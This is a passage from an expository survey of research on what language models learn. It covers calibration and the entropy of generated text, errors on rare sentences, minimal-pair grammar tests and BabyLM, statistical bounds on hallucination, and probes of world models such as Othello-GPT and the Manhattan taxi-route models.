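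*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a base model's probabilities are a good measure of confidence in the answers of its post-trained version. For all five Qwen3 models, these probabilities did worse than agreement among the post-trained model's own answers. This result doesn't show that base models are poorly calibrated on their own answers, because the experiment scored text that another model had written.

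Post-trained models also do badly when a user asks for a random choice. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 such models for random numbers from named distributions, and the answers were often far from those distributions. They then trained each model once on the full probabilities of the possible answers and once on single numbers drawn at random. Both methods typically cut the error by a factor of two to four, even on types of distribution that were not in the training data. Training on single numbers used about ten times as many updates, but when both methods used the same number, their results were statistically indistinguishable.

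In this experiment, single observations conveyed the distribution about as well as soft labels did. The task was much easier than learning from natural text, though, because the prompt named the distribution and training repeated each prompt with fresh draws.

### The entropy of generated text

Long passages have too many possible versions to sample and group by meaning. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a check that needs no grouping. It compares a model's average loss per token on text the model wrote freely, which estimates the entropy of that text, with its loss on text that people wrote. If the model had learned the distribution of human text perfectly, the two figures would be equal, because both texts would come from the same distribution.

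In the coffee example, a model that gives "milk" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each is overconfident, which shows up as a gap between its loss on human text, 1.85 nats, and the entropy of its own choices, 0.11 nats. A model that gives each of the three words a third has a loss and an entropy of 1.10 nats, so it passes the test even though its probabilities are wrong. The two values must therefore be equal if a model has learned the distribution, but their being equal doesn't prove that it has.

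Cao and colleagues tested base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly over the continuation. The entropy of the models' own text was higher and kept rising. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the highest-entropy passages were incoherent, and the lowest-entropy ones were repetitive or copied from the training data.

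The usual explanation is that errors compound. Once the model picks a token that a person would hardly ever have written there, it has to continue from a kind of context that was rare in its training data. Its next prediction is less certain, which makes another odd choice more likely.

Larger models were not much better at avoiding this on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues modelled the gap between entropy and loss as proportional to a power of model size. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the power was about −0.05 on average, so a model ten times as large would have a gap only 11% smaller. For code it was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap. The gap shrank faster with size in the newer model families, with powers of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code, possibly because their developers finished pretraining on better and less varied text.

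To explain the difference between prose and code, Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified model that goes off course whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. How often this happens depends on how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. If the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, the total probability of words seen once shrinks in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power 1/α − 1. In code, α is about 1.5, which gives a power of −0.33. In the stories, α is about 1.1, which gives −0.10. The decline is slower there because more text keeps bringing in new rare words. Both predictions are close to the measured values. On Wikipedia, α is slightly below 1, where the derivation no longer strictly holds. With only three kinds of text, the agreement could be a coincidence, and Cao and colleagues call for tests on more.

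The rising entropy counts against the claim that base models have learned the distribution of whole passages. The models may still give good next-token probabilities in contexts that people wrote, which is all the training loss measures. But entropy would not rise this way in a model with no excess loss, so the rise also shows that some of the small errors per token are real.

### Why truncated sampling doesn't solve the problem

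Products that generate text usually reduce this drift by making the model less likely to choose an odd token. Truncated sampling discards the least likely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together have 95% of the probability. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, makes likely tokens more likely without discarding the others.

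Truncation and lower temperatures both change the probabilities that the model learned in training. If truncation removes a token that a person would have used, the model's loss on that token becomes infinite. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures reduced the entropy of the generated text but increased the loss on human text. The temperature that closed the gap between entropy and loss was about the same for small and large models, which fits the finding that they drift by similar amounts.

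Instruction tuning generally had the same two effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much. Llama 3 was an exception, but other users had reported problems with the Llama 3 models, and Cao and colleagues suspect an unresolved fault in the tokenizer configuration. The results help explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. Cao and colleagues prove that the increase in loss is avoidable in principle. Their procedure makes a token less probable if it tends to lead to high-entropy text later on, but it requires accurate predictions of that entropy and would be far too slow in practice.

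Text that a model writes therefore depends on the sampling rule as well as on what the model learned. *GRAFT* (2026) studies a different type of language model and compares it with GPT-2. Changing only the sampling rule took the same trained GPT-2 model from using no rare words to using 1.27 times as many as people do. Researchers who want to know whether a model has learned about rare words have to use its unmodified probabilities.

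### Rare sentences

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, created a language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Because this model generated every sentence, the probability it assigned to a sentence was the true one. They trained new models on a million of its sentences, then compared the probabilities these models assigned to 500,000 others with the true ones.

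The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability. Any imperfect model underestimates real sentences on average, because the average of log(q/p) over sentences drawn from the true distribution is minus the KL divergence. The underestimates also grew with the rarity of the sentence, which is more informative. Rare sentences tend to be long, which gives errors more chances to add up, but LeBrun and colleagues found that the errors in long sentences were larger than this alone would produce.

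To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The models gave heavily damaged sentences too much probability. The missing probability had gone partly to strings that hardly belong to the language, and not to common sentences. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) used a similar set-up and linked this overestimation to the poor text that such models generate.

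When LeBrun and colleagues increased the training data to 30 million sentences, the errors shrank and then levelled off. A model of that size could still learn more from predicting one observed word at a time. A GPT-2 of the same size, trained first on ordinary web text and then on only a million of the artificial sentences, reached a perplexity of 20.9, compared with 21.6 for the model trained on 30 million. However, the pretrained models still underestimated rare sentences more than common ones.

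These experiments were tiny by current standards. No training sentence was longer than 128 tokens, so 30 million of them contain at most 4 billion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. LeBrun and colleagues also caution that the output of a small GPT-2 is probably less structured than real language. No one seems to have published the same test with a large recent model, although researchers could treat the output of one large open model as the language and train another on it.

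The evidence from larger models is less direct. The slow improvement Cao and colleagues found on prose is consistent with rare words and ideas still being a problem at 70 billion parameters, but they did not measure errors on rare text separately. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier work, concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge, and that common evaluation practices obscure these failures. The survey is about knowledge of rare subjects, and a model can lack a fact without assigning the wrong probability to rare sentences in general.

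*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that word frequencies fall off slightly faster in the output of leading models than in their training text, so rare words appear a little too rarely. It attributes this to post-training, which is plausible because instruction tuning lowers entropy, but the sampling rule can have the same effect. The finding applies to finished assistants. In LeBrun and colleagues' experiments, models trained only to predict text made the opposite error and assigned too much probability to unlikely strings.

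## How to test for grammar and factual knowledge

The models in LeBrun and colleagues' experiments gave damaged sentences too much probability. A model can do this and still give an intact sentence a higher probability than a damaged copy of it. Most grammar tests check only whether the intact sentence gets the higher probability. Tests of factual knowledge also compare probabilities, but their results depend heavily on how often the training text mentioned each fact.

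### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". Researchers multiply the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of each sentence, and the model passes if the grammatical sentence comes out likelier. Suppose a model gives these probabilities after "Mary":

| Sentence | Verb | "her" | "bike" | Product |
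|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary likes her bike | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.00000024 |
| Mary like her bike | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.000000006 |

The model gives the grammatical sentence 40 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, a difference of 3.7 nats in log probability, so it passes this pair. Its score on a whole test is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would give 50%.

Word frequency can also affect the result. "Like" is much more common in English than "likes", so a model that had learned only word frequencies would fail this pair, but it would pass if the subject were "the girls". Such a model would get a perfect score on a test with only plural subjects, but only 50% on a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. Researchers can also correct for frequency by subtracting the logarithm of each word's overall frequency from its log probability. If "like"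 is ten times as common as "likes", this raises the difference in the example from 3.7 to 6.0 nats.

Even with that correction, a model could choose the right verb by using common word pairs, such as "girls like". A harder item puts a misleading noun next to the verb, as in "The girl with the dogs likes her bike". A model that used only the neighbouring word would give a higher probability to "like".

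### Why the two sentences must mean the same

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers compare sentences in pairs. A sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to express its message and how likely they are to make a grammatical mistake. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. If both sentences in a pair express nearly the same message, the message's probability largely cancels out, and the difference between the sentences' probabilities reflects the grammar.

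Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. For pairs that people had rated, larger differences in the ratings also tended to accompany larger differences in the model's log probabilities. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time.

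When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Corrections for length and word frequency helped only a little. Leivada and colleagues see this as a discrepancy between models and people, who can judge a sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model that knows grammar well should show this overlap in scores, because some messages are far more common than others.

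The reply is a convincing defence of minimal pairs, but it also limits what they can prove. A model that passes has learned that one form is less likely than another, which doesn't require a general notion of an ungrammatical sentence. Asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't settle the matter either, because it could fail for lack of practice with questions or with the word "grammatical".

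### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

Large models train on far more text than any person encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, therefore limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. Published estimates of how many words children hear by age five range from 6 to 60 million. The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. The sets cover 12 kinds of construction, and their sentences are generated from templates.

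*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from the first three editions of the BabyLM Challenge and related studies. The best model was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learned both to predict the next token and to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2, which learned only to predict the next token, did worse.

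For the 2026 edition, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports the scores of the organisers' reference models trained on 10 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries as of September 8, ranked by average score on nine tests. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best score posted by May 6 for a model trained on 100 million words.

| Model | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
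|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2026 reference model | 10 million | 65% |
| GPT-BERT, 2026 reference model | 10 million | 72% |
| Ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 67% to 73% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| Best posted by May 2026 | 100 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | – | about 90% |

Scores haven't risen since 2024, apparently in part because the rules changed. In the first two editions, models could be trained on the same text any number of times, and the organisers noticed that more passes improved the results. Since 2025 they have allowed only about ten passes. The 2024 winning team had also replaced much of the standard training text with its own selection.

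Bazin and colleagues point out that children hear each sentence once, so even ten passes over the training text is generous for a model meant to imitate them. They also found that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words and that the kind of text matters surprisingly little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A modest amount of text therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn much of what BLiMP tests about common constructions.

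Rare constructions are harder to learn. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who always moved the first one would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.22% of the sentences in its child-like training text contained direct evidence for the correct rule. Many linguists have argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, since they learn such rules from so little evidence.

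Yang and colleagues wrote minimal pairs for this rule and three other rare phenomena. According to Bazin and colleagues, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words passed 65% of them. It did barely better than chance on questions, and training on more text, up to 100 million words, or on a different mixture of text didn't help much. Children apply the question rule consistently from about four and a half. The results are consistent with both groups' conclusions. Yang and colleagues conclude that such generalisations are possible without inborn grammar, since models without it did better than chance overall, but that children learn more efficiently. Bazin and colleagues stress that no model has reached human performance from a child's amount of text, so the models haven't refuted the linguists' argument.

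### Languages that no people speak

Noam Chomsky has argued that language models can't explain human language because they learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as real ones. In 2024 Kallini and colleagues tested this claim by training GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. They reported that some of the altered versions were harder for the models to learn.

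*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a similar difference. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 0.83 on English, 1.63 on a version in which negation followed an odd-or-even rule, and 1.81 on a version with reversed sentences. Reversal can be undone, so the reversed text is exactly as unpredictable as the original, and the higher loss must come from how the model or its tokenizer handles it. The experiment trained only one model per language, so it doesn't show how much the results vary from run to run.

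Other altered languages make the comparison unfair. Randomly shuffling a ten-word sentence can add as much as 15.1 nats of entropy (the logarithm of the number of possible orders), or about 1.5 nats per word. No learner could remove that extra loss. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection to the hardest language in Kallini and colleagues' study, which consisted of random shuffles. After reviewing the literature, it concludes that models often learn real and impossible languages equally well, and that the impossible languages they find difficult are simply more complex or random.

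*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the same method to several languages besides English. GPT-2 often found the altered version of a language easier than the original, and no measure of difficulty separated the real languages from the impossible ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from less to more impossible without a linguistic theory to justify the order. Hunter objected in 2025 that their study had no proper comparison with languages built from constituents, the nested phrases that make up human sentences.

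The later work has weakened the claim that next-token training favours human-like languages, but not the evidence that models learn English grammar from English text. If anything, models that also learn unnatural rules must be getting much of their grammar from the statistics of the text, and less from a built-in preference for the kinds of rules found in human languages.

### Learning structure from nearby words first

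Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, explain mathematically how a model could learn nested structure by predicting tokens. They use an artificial language in which each text has a tree structure. The top symbol turns into two lower symbols, much as a sentence divides into a subject and a predicate. Each of those turns into two more, and a third step produces eight tokens. In one version, every level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can turn into any of eight pairs. The model sees only the tokens and has to predict the last one.

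The second-to-last token is the most useful clue to the last token because both come from the same symbol one step up. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formulas, knowing that token cuts the possibilities for the last token from 32 to about 8.7 on average. Knowing the previous three tokens leaves about 3.1 possibilities, and knowing all seven leaves 1.7.

Correlations between tokens get weaker with distance. In a small training set, the weak ones look the same as coincidences, so the model can't learn from them yet. A correlation becomes detectable when it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. For this language, that takes roughly 340 examples for the nearest token, 22,000 for the next two and 1.4 million for the first four. Each further level takes 64 times as much data as the one before.

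The hidden symbols become learnable in the same order. Two pairs of tokens that come from the same symbol have the same correlations with the rest of the text, so the model can learn to treat them alike. In English, "the dog" and "my aunt" can both come before "was asleep", which is a clue they are the same kind of phrase. Once a model represents such pairs by their common symbol, it can learn relationships between symbols instead of memorising every combination of tokens.

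When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on this language, the loss fell in steps, as the theory predicts. They also tested part of the theory on lines from Shakespeare and Wikipedia articles. Models with a short context stopped improving after less training text than models with a long one, and Cagnetta and Wyart could predict these stopping points from the correlations between tokens.

This artificial language is simpler than real grammar because its trees have a fixed shape, its rules are equally likely and it has no ambiguity. The theory may still help explain why small models do well on most of BLiMP but fail on questions, a rare sentence type in which the correct choice depends on words that are far apart.

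### Getting facts out of a base model

Researchers turn a question into an unfinished sentence for the base model to continue. To test whether a model has learned when Stephen King's *The Shining* came out, they can give it "*The Shining* was published in" and check whether "1977" is the most likely year to come next. They can also compare the probabilities of complete statements that differ only in the year, as in a minimal pair. Or they can put a few answered questions before the real one so that the model continues the pattern. This doesn't work with very small models. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models hadn't trained on enough text to pick up a task from answered examples, and cite earlier evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

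A model can complete a sentence correctly without having learned the fact, because a common answer may be a good guess. It may also get a fact wrong in one wording but right in another, or complete it only in the direction in which its training text stated it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing.

Whether a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the training text mentions it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, while other people's birthdays may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The training loss helps explain the difference, because a model that has no idea of someone's birthday can at best give each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9 nats. Storing the date avoids that loss every time the text mentions it. A birthday takes about as much room to store whether the text mentions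 it once or a thousand times, so a model with limited room lowers its loss most by storing the ones mentioned most often.

Repetition also helps a model store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the facts.

### How much a model stores, and what counts as memorising

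Morris and colleagues got their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, since one random string doesn't help predict another. Suppose such a string takes 704 bits to write down. If a trained model gives the string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁴, someone with the model would need only 104 bits to specify it, so the model has stored the other 600. They added up the stored bits over the whole training set and enlarged the set until the total stopped rising.

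With ordinary text, some of the saving comes from generalisation, because a model that has learned English needs fewer bits to encode any English sentence. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the saving beyond what a reference model achieves. If an email takes 300 bits to encode with the reference model and 120 with the tested model, the tested model has memorised 180 bits of it.

Even random strings can give a model something general to learn. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained small sets of added parameters on random strings that take 704 bits each to write down. Before training, a small Qwen2.5 model needed 1,068 bits to encode such a string, because its predictions favoured ordinary text. In the run with the most strings, training reduced this to about 840 bits even for strings that were not in the training data, so the model had learned what random strings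 look like in general. It never encoded a training string in fewer than 704 bits, so the method correctly counted no memorisation.

Estimates of capacity depend on the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares the figure from Morris and colleagues with the roughly 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found using artificial facts. The highest estimate for the added parameters was also 2 bits, though that is a lower bound. The estimate from random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* was lower still.

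At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters has room for about 235 million birthdays, at 8.5 bits each. That assumes it stores nothing else and needs no space for the names.

### Why a calibrated model states some falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well will make some false statements, even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact. Systematic facts, such as the sum of two numbers, follow from rules that a model might learn.

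Suppose the training text consists of a million documents that each state one person's birthday, and 200,000 of them are about someone who appears in no other document. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its person appears in none of the others. We can therefore estimate that about 20% of new documents will be about someone who isn't in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

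A model that matched the distribution of such documents would therefore write about people missing from its training text about 20% of the time. It would have to guess their birthdays and would be right about once in 365 tries, so about 19.9% of its statements would be false. It could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays from the training text, but it would then give those birthdays too much probability and the unseen ones none. Kalai and Vempala prove that the share of false statements is at least the share of facts that appear once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. With a miscalibration of 5 percentage points, at least about 15% of the statements in this example would still be false.

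Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions and answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They count the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about as high as this share. They also argue that a model that gave high probability only to true statements could sort true from false, so if statements can't be sorted this way, the model must generate some errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) summarises the result as a rate of false output at least twice the rate of sorting mistakes, apart from calibration terms. If the model would missort 10% of statements, at least about 20% of its output would be false.

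These proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from the same source as the text the model is trying to match, and they state only true facts.
- True statements are rare among the plausible ones, as with one correct birthday out of 365.
- The training text gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true. In a weaker version, some may be likelier than others, but only up to a fixed factor.

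Real text violates all of these assumptions to some extent. Websites copy from one another, writers make mistakes, and an unfamiliar name can reveal a person's nationality or approximate age. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative if the training text is too large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

A model can also make fewer false statements if it is less well calibrated. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns deliberately shifted probability towards facts that a model had learned well, and its false statements became less frequent. The drawback is that the model matches the distribution of text less closely. Developers can instead train an assistant to answer "I don't know", which isn't an error under the 2025 version of the argument. Base models rarely give this answer, presumably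 because people seldom publish documents about what they don't know.

The bound is also a poor guide to how often users will see errors. In the example, 20% is a share of the training documents. Users who ask mostly about famous people would get far fewer wrong birthdays, while those who ask about obscure people could get more, because a model can also fail to store a birthday that appeared once.

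## How to test whether a model tracks the situation a text describes

A model can store a person's birthday because it is the same in every document that mentions it, but the situation a text describes is new each time, so the model has to work it out from the text. For example, if a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a coat pocket, the best prediction after "She took the key out of the" depends on where the key is by then, which the model has to infer from earlier sentences.

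Whether a model tracks the situation is hard to test with ordinary stories, because nobody can write down the complete situation after every word. Most researchers therefore use games, maps and other artificial worlds, where a short program can calculate the situation exactly. In the board game Othello, for example, a transcript lists only the squares where the players placed their discs. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the discs' current colours, which are not in the transcript.

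### Probes, controls and interventions

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. To test whether they contain the state of the board, researchers run the model on many games and save its activations after each move. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations what is on each square, and test the probe on games that weren't used to train it.

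A successful probe proves little by itself, because the activations of any network contain some trace of its input, and a powerful probe could compute part of the board from that trace. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random parameters and compare the results. Even if the probe does much better on the trained network, the information it finds may have no effect on the network's predictions.

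Researchers then intervene by changing the model's activations to correspond to a different board. They let the model finish its calculation and check whether the moves it predicts are legal on the new board. If they are, the model uses the board information in its activations.

### Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It received no rules and no information about which squares are adjacent. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate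 of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, did little better on Othello-GPT than on an untrained network, but a two-layer probe did far better. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later got even better results from a linear probe by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives each probe's lowest error at any layer.

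| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

The labels matter because the players alternate. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black if m × t is +1 and white if it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so a linear probe can't get the colour from them, but a two-layer probe can. The two-layer probe was presumably doing the multiplication itself, which is why success with a simple probe is better evidence of what the model represents.

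For the intervention, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. With the edit, the average was only 0.06 on boards that can't arise in legal play, so the model wasn't relying on similar games from its training data. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors with a simpler edit, which added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

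Other groups have found representations of the board in similar models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can recover the board state even from a one-layer version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

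Othello-GPT's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the model seems to combine several methods.

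### When the situation is uncertain

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but a text often leaves its reader unsure of the situation. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model tracks the probability of each possible situation. They call these probabilities, taken together, a belief state.

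One example is a sequence that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point can use Bayes' rule to work out which of the three comes next, just as a reader can infer a writer's nationality from spelling.

Suppose the first digit is 1. The odds are two to one that it is the fixed 1 rather than the random digit, because the random digit is 1 only half the time. If the second digit is 0, the odds become even, because the fixed 1 is followed by a random digit, which is 0 half the time, while the random digit is always followed by the fixed 0. If the first two digits are instead 0 and 1, they must be the fixed pair, because a random digit is never followed by a 1.

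| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Next digit is 0 | The one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in all three cases, so distinguishing them doesn't lower a model's loss on that digit. The difference only helps predict the digit after that. A model could compute the difference only then, because it can still read the earlier digits, so an experiment is needed to show whether it represents the difference in advance.

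Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other artificial processes. For one of them, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the model's 64 final-layer activations to belief states reproduced the fractal. It still did so when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief state went with which context.

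The other process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The model still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but not distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The information about belief states was spread over several layers and partly missing from the last one, which only has to predict the next token. This evidence comes from probing, not intervention, so it shows that the model represents the belief states but not that its predictions depend on them.

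### Taxi routes and an impossible map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the situation. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

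"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and others from random walks. All the models nearly always predicted a legal turn, and a probe recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

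Two further tests used longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. If the situations differ and a continuation is legal in only one of them, the model should accept it only in that one. This is part of what they call distinction. They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns.

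| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The random-walk model did best but still failed half of the compression test. When Vafa and colleagues replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid. They also reconstructed a street map from its routes, and the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model had no coherent map.

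### The map inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. Without the edit, it never chose that turn, and edits that moved the taxi to random intersections produced it in 8% of cases.

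The model made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position on this map. It represents thousands of intersections with a limited number of activations, so their representations overlap. On unusual routes, the signal for the true intersection weakened, and the signal for a wrong one could become stronger. The model then gave turns that would have been legal at another intersection. The random errors that Vafa and colleagues used for comparison don't have this pattern, so they couldn't rule out that the model had a good map but tracked the taxi's position unreliably.

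The destinations in the test routes were typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Some failures remained, but the improvement is good evidence that the position signal was a large part of the problem.

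In each of 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test, the activations correctly encoded the intersection where both routes ended. The failures came later, on long continuations where the model lost track of its position.

In the two models trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with the same accuracy. The amount of training data probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The model trained on altered maps was the same size as the random-walk model and had more than a third as much data, yet it did about as badly as the other shortest-route model, which had far less. Random walks also show many more of the possible turns at an intersection than shortest routes do.

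Othello follows a similar pattern. The model trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests, while a model trained on tournament games did poorly. The tournament model had only about 112,000 training games, so the amount of data may explain more of the difference in this case. People write with a purpose, which makes human text more like tournament games than random ones. The success of models trained on random moves may therefore not carry over to language models.

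### Predicting orbits without the force of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts planets' orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

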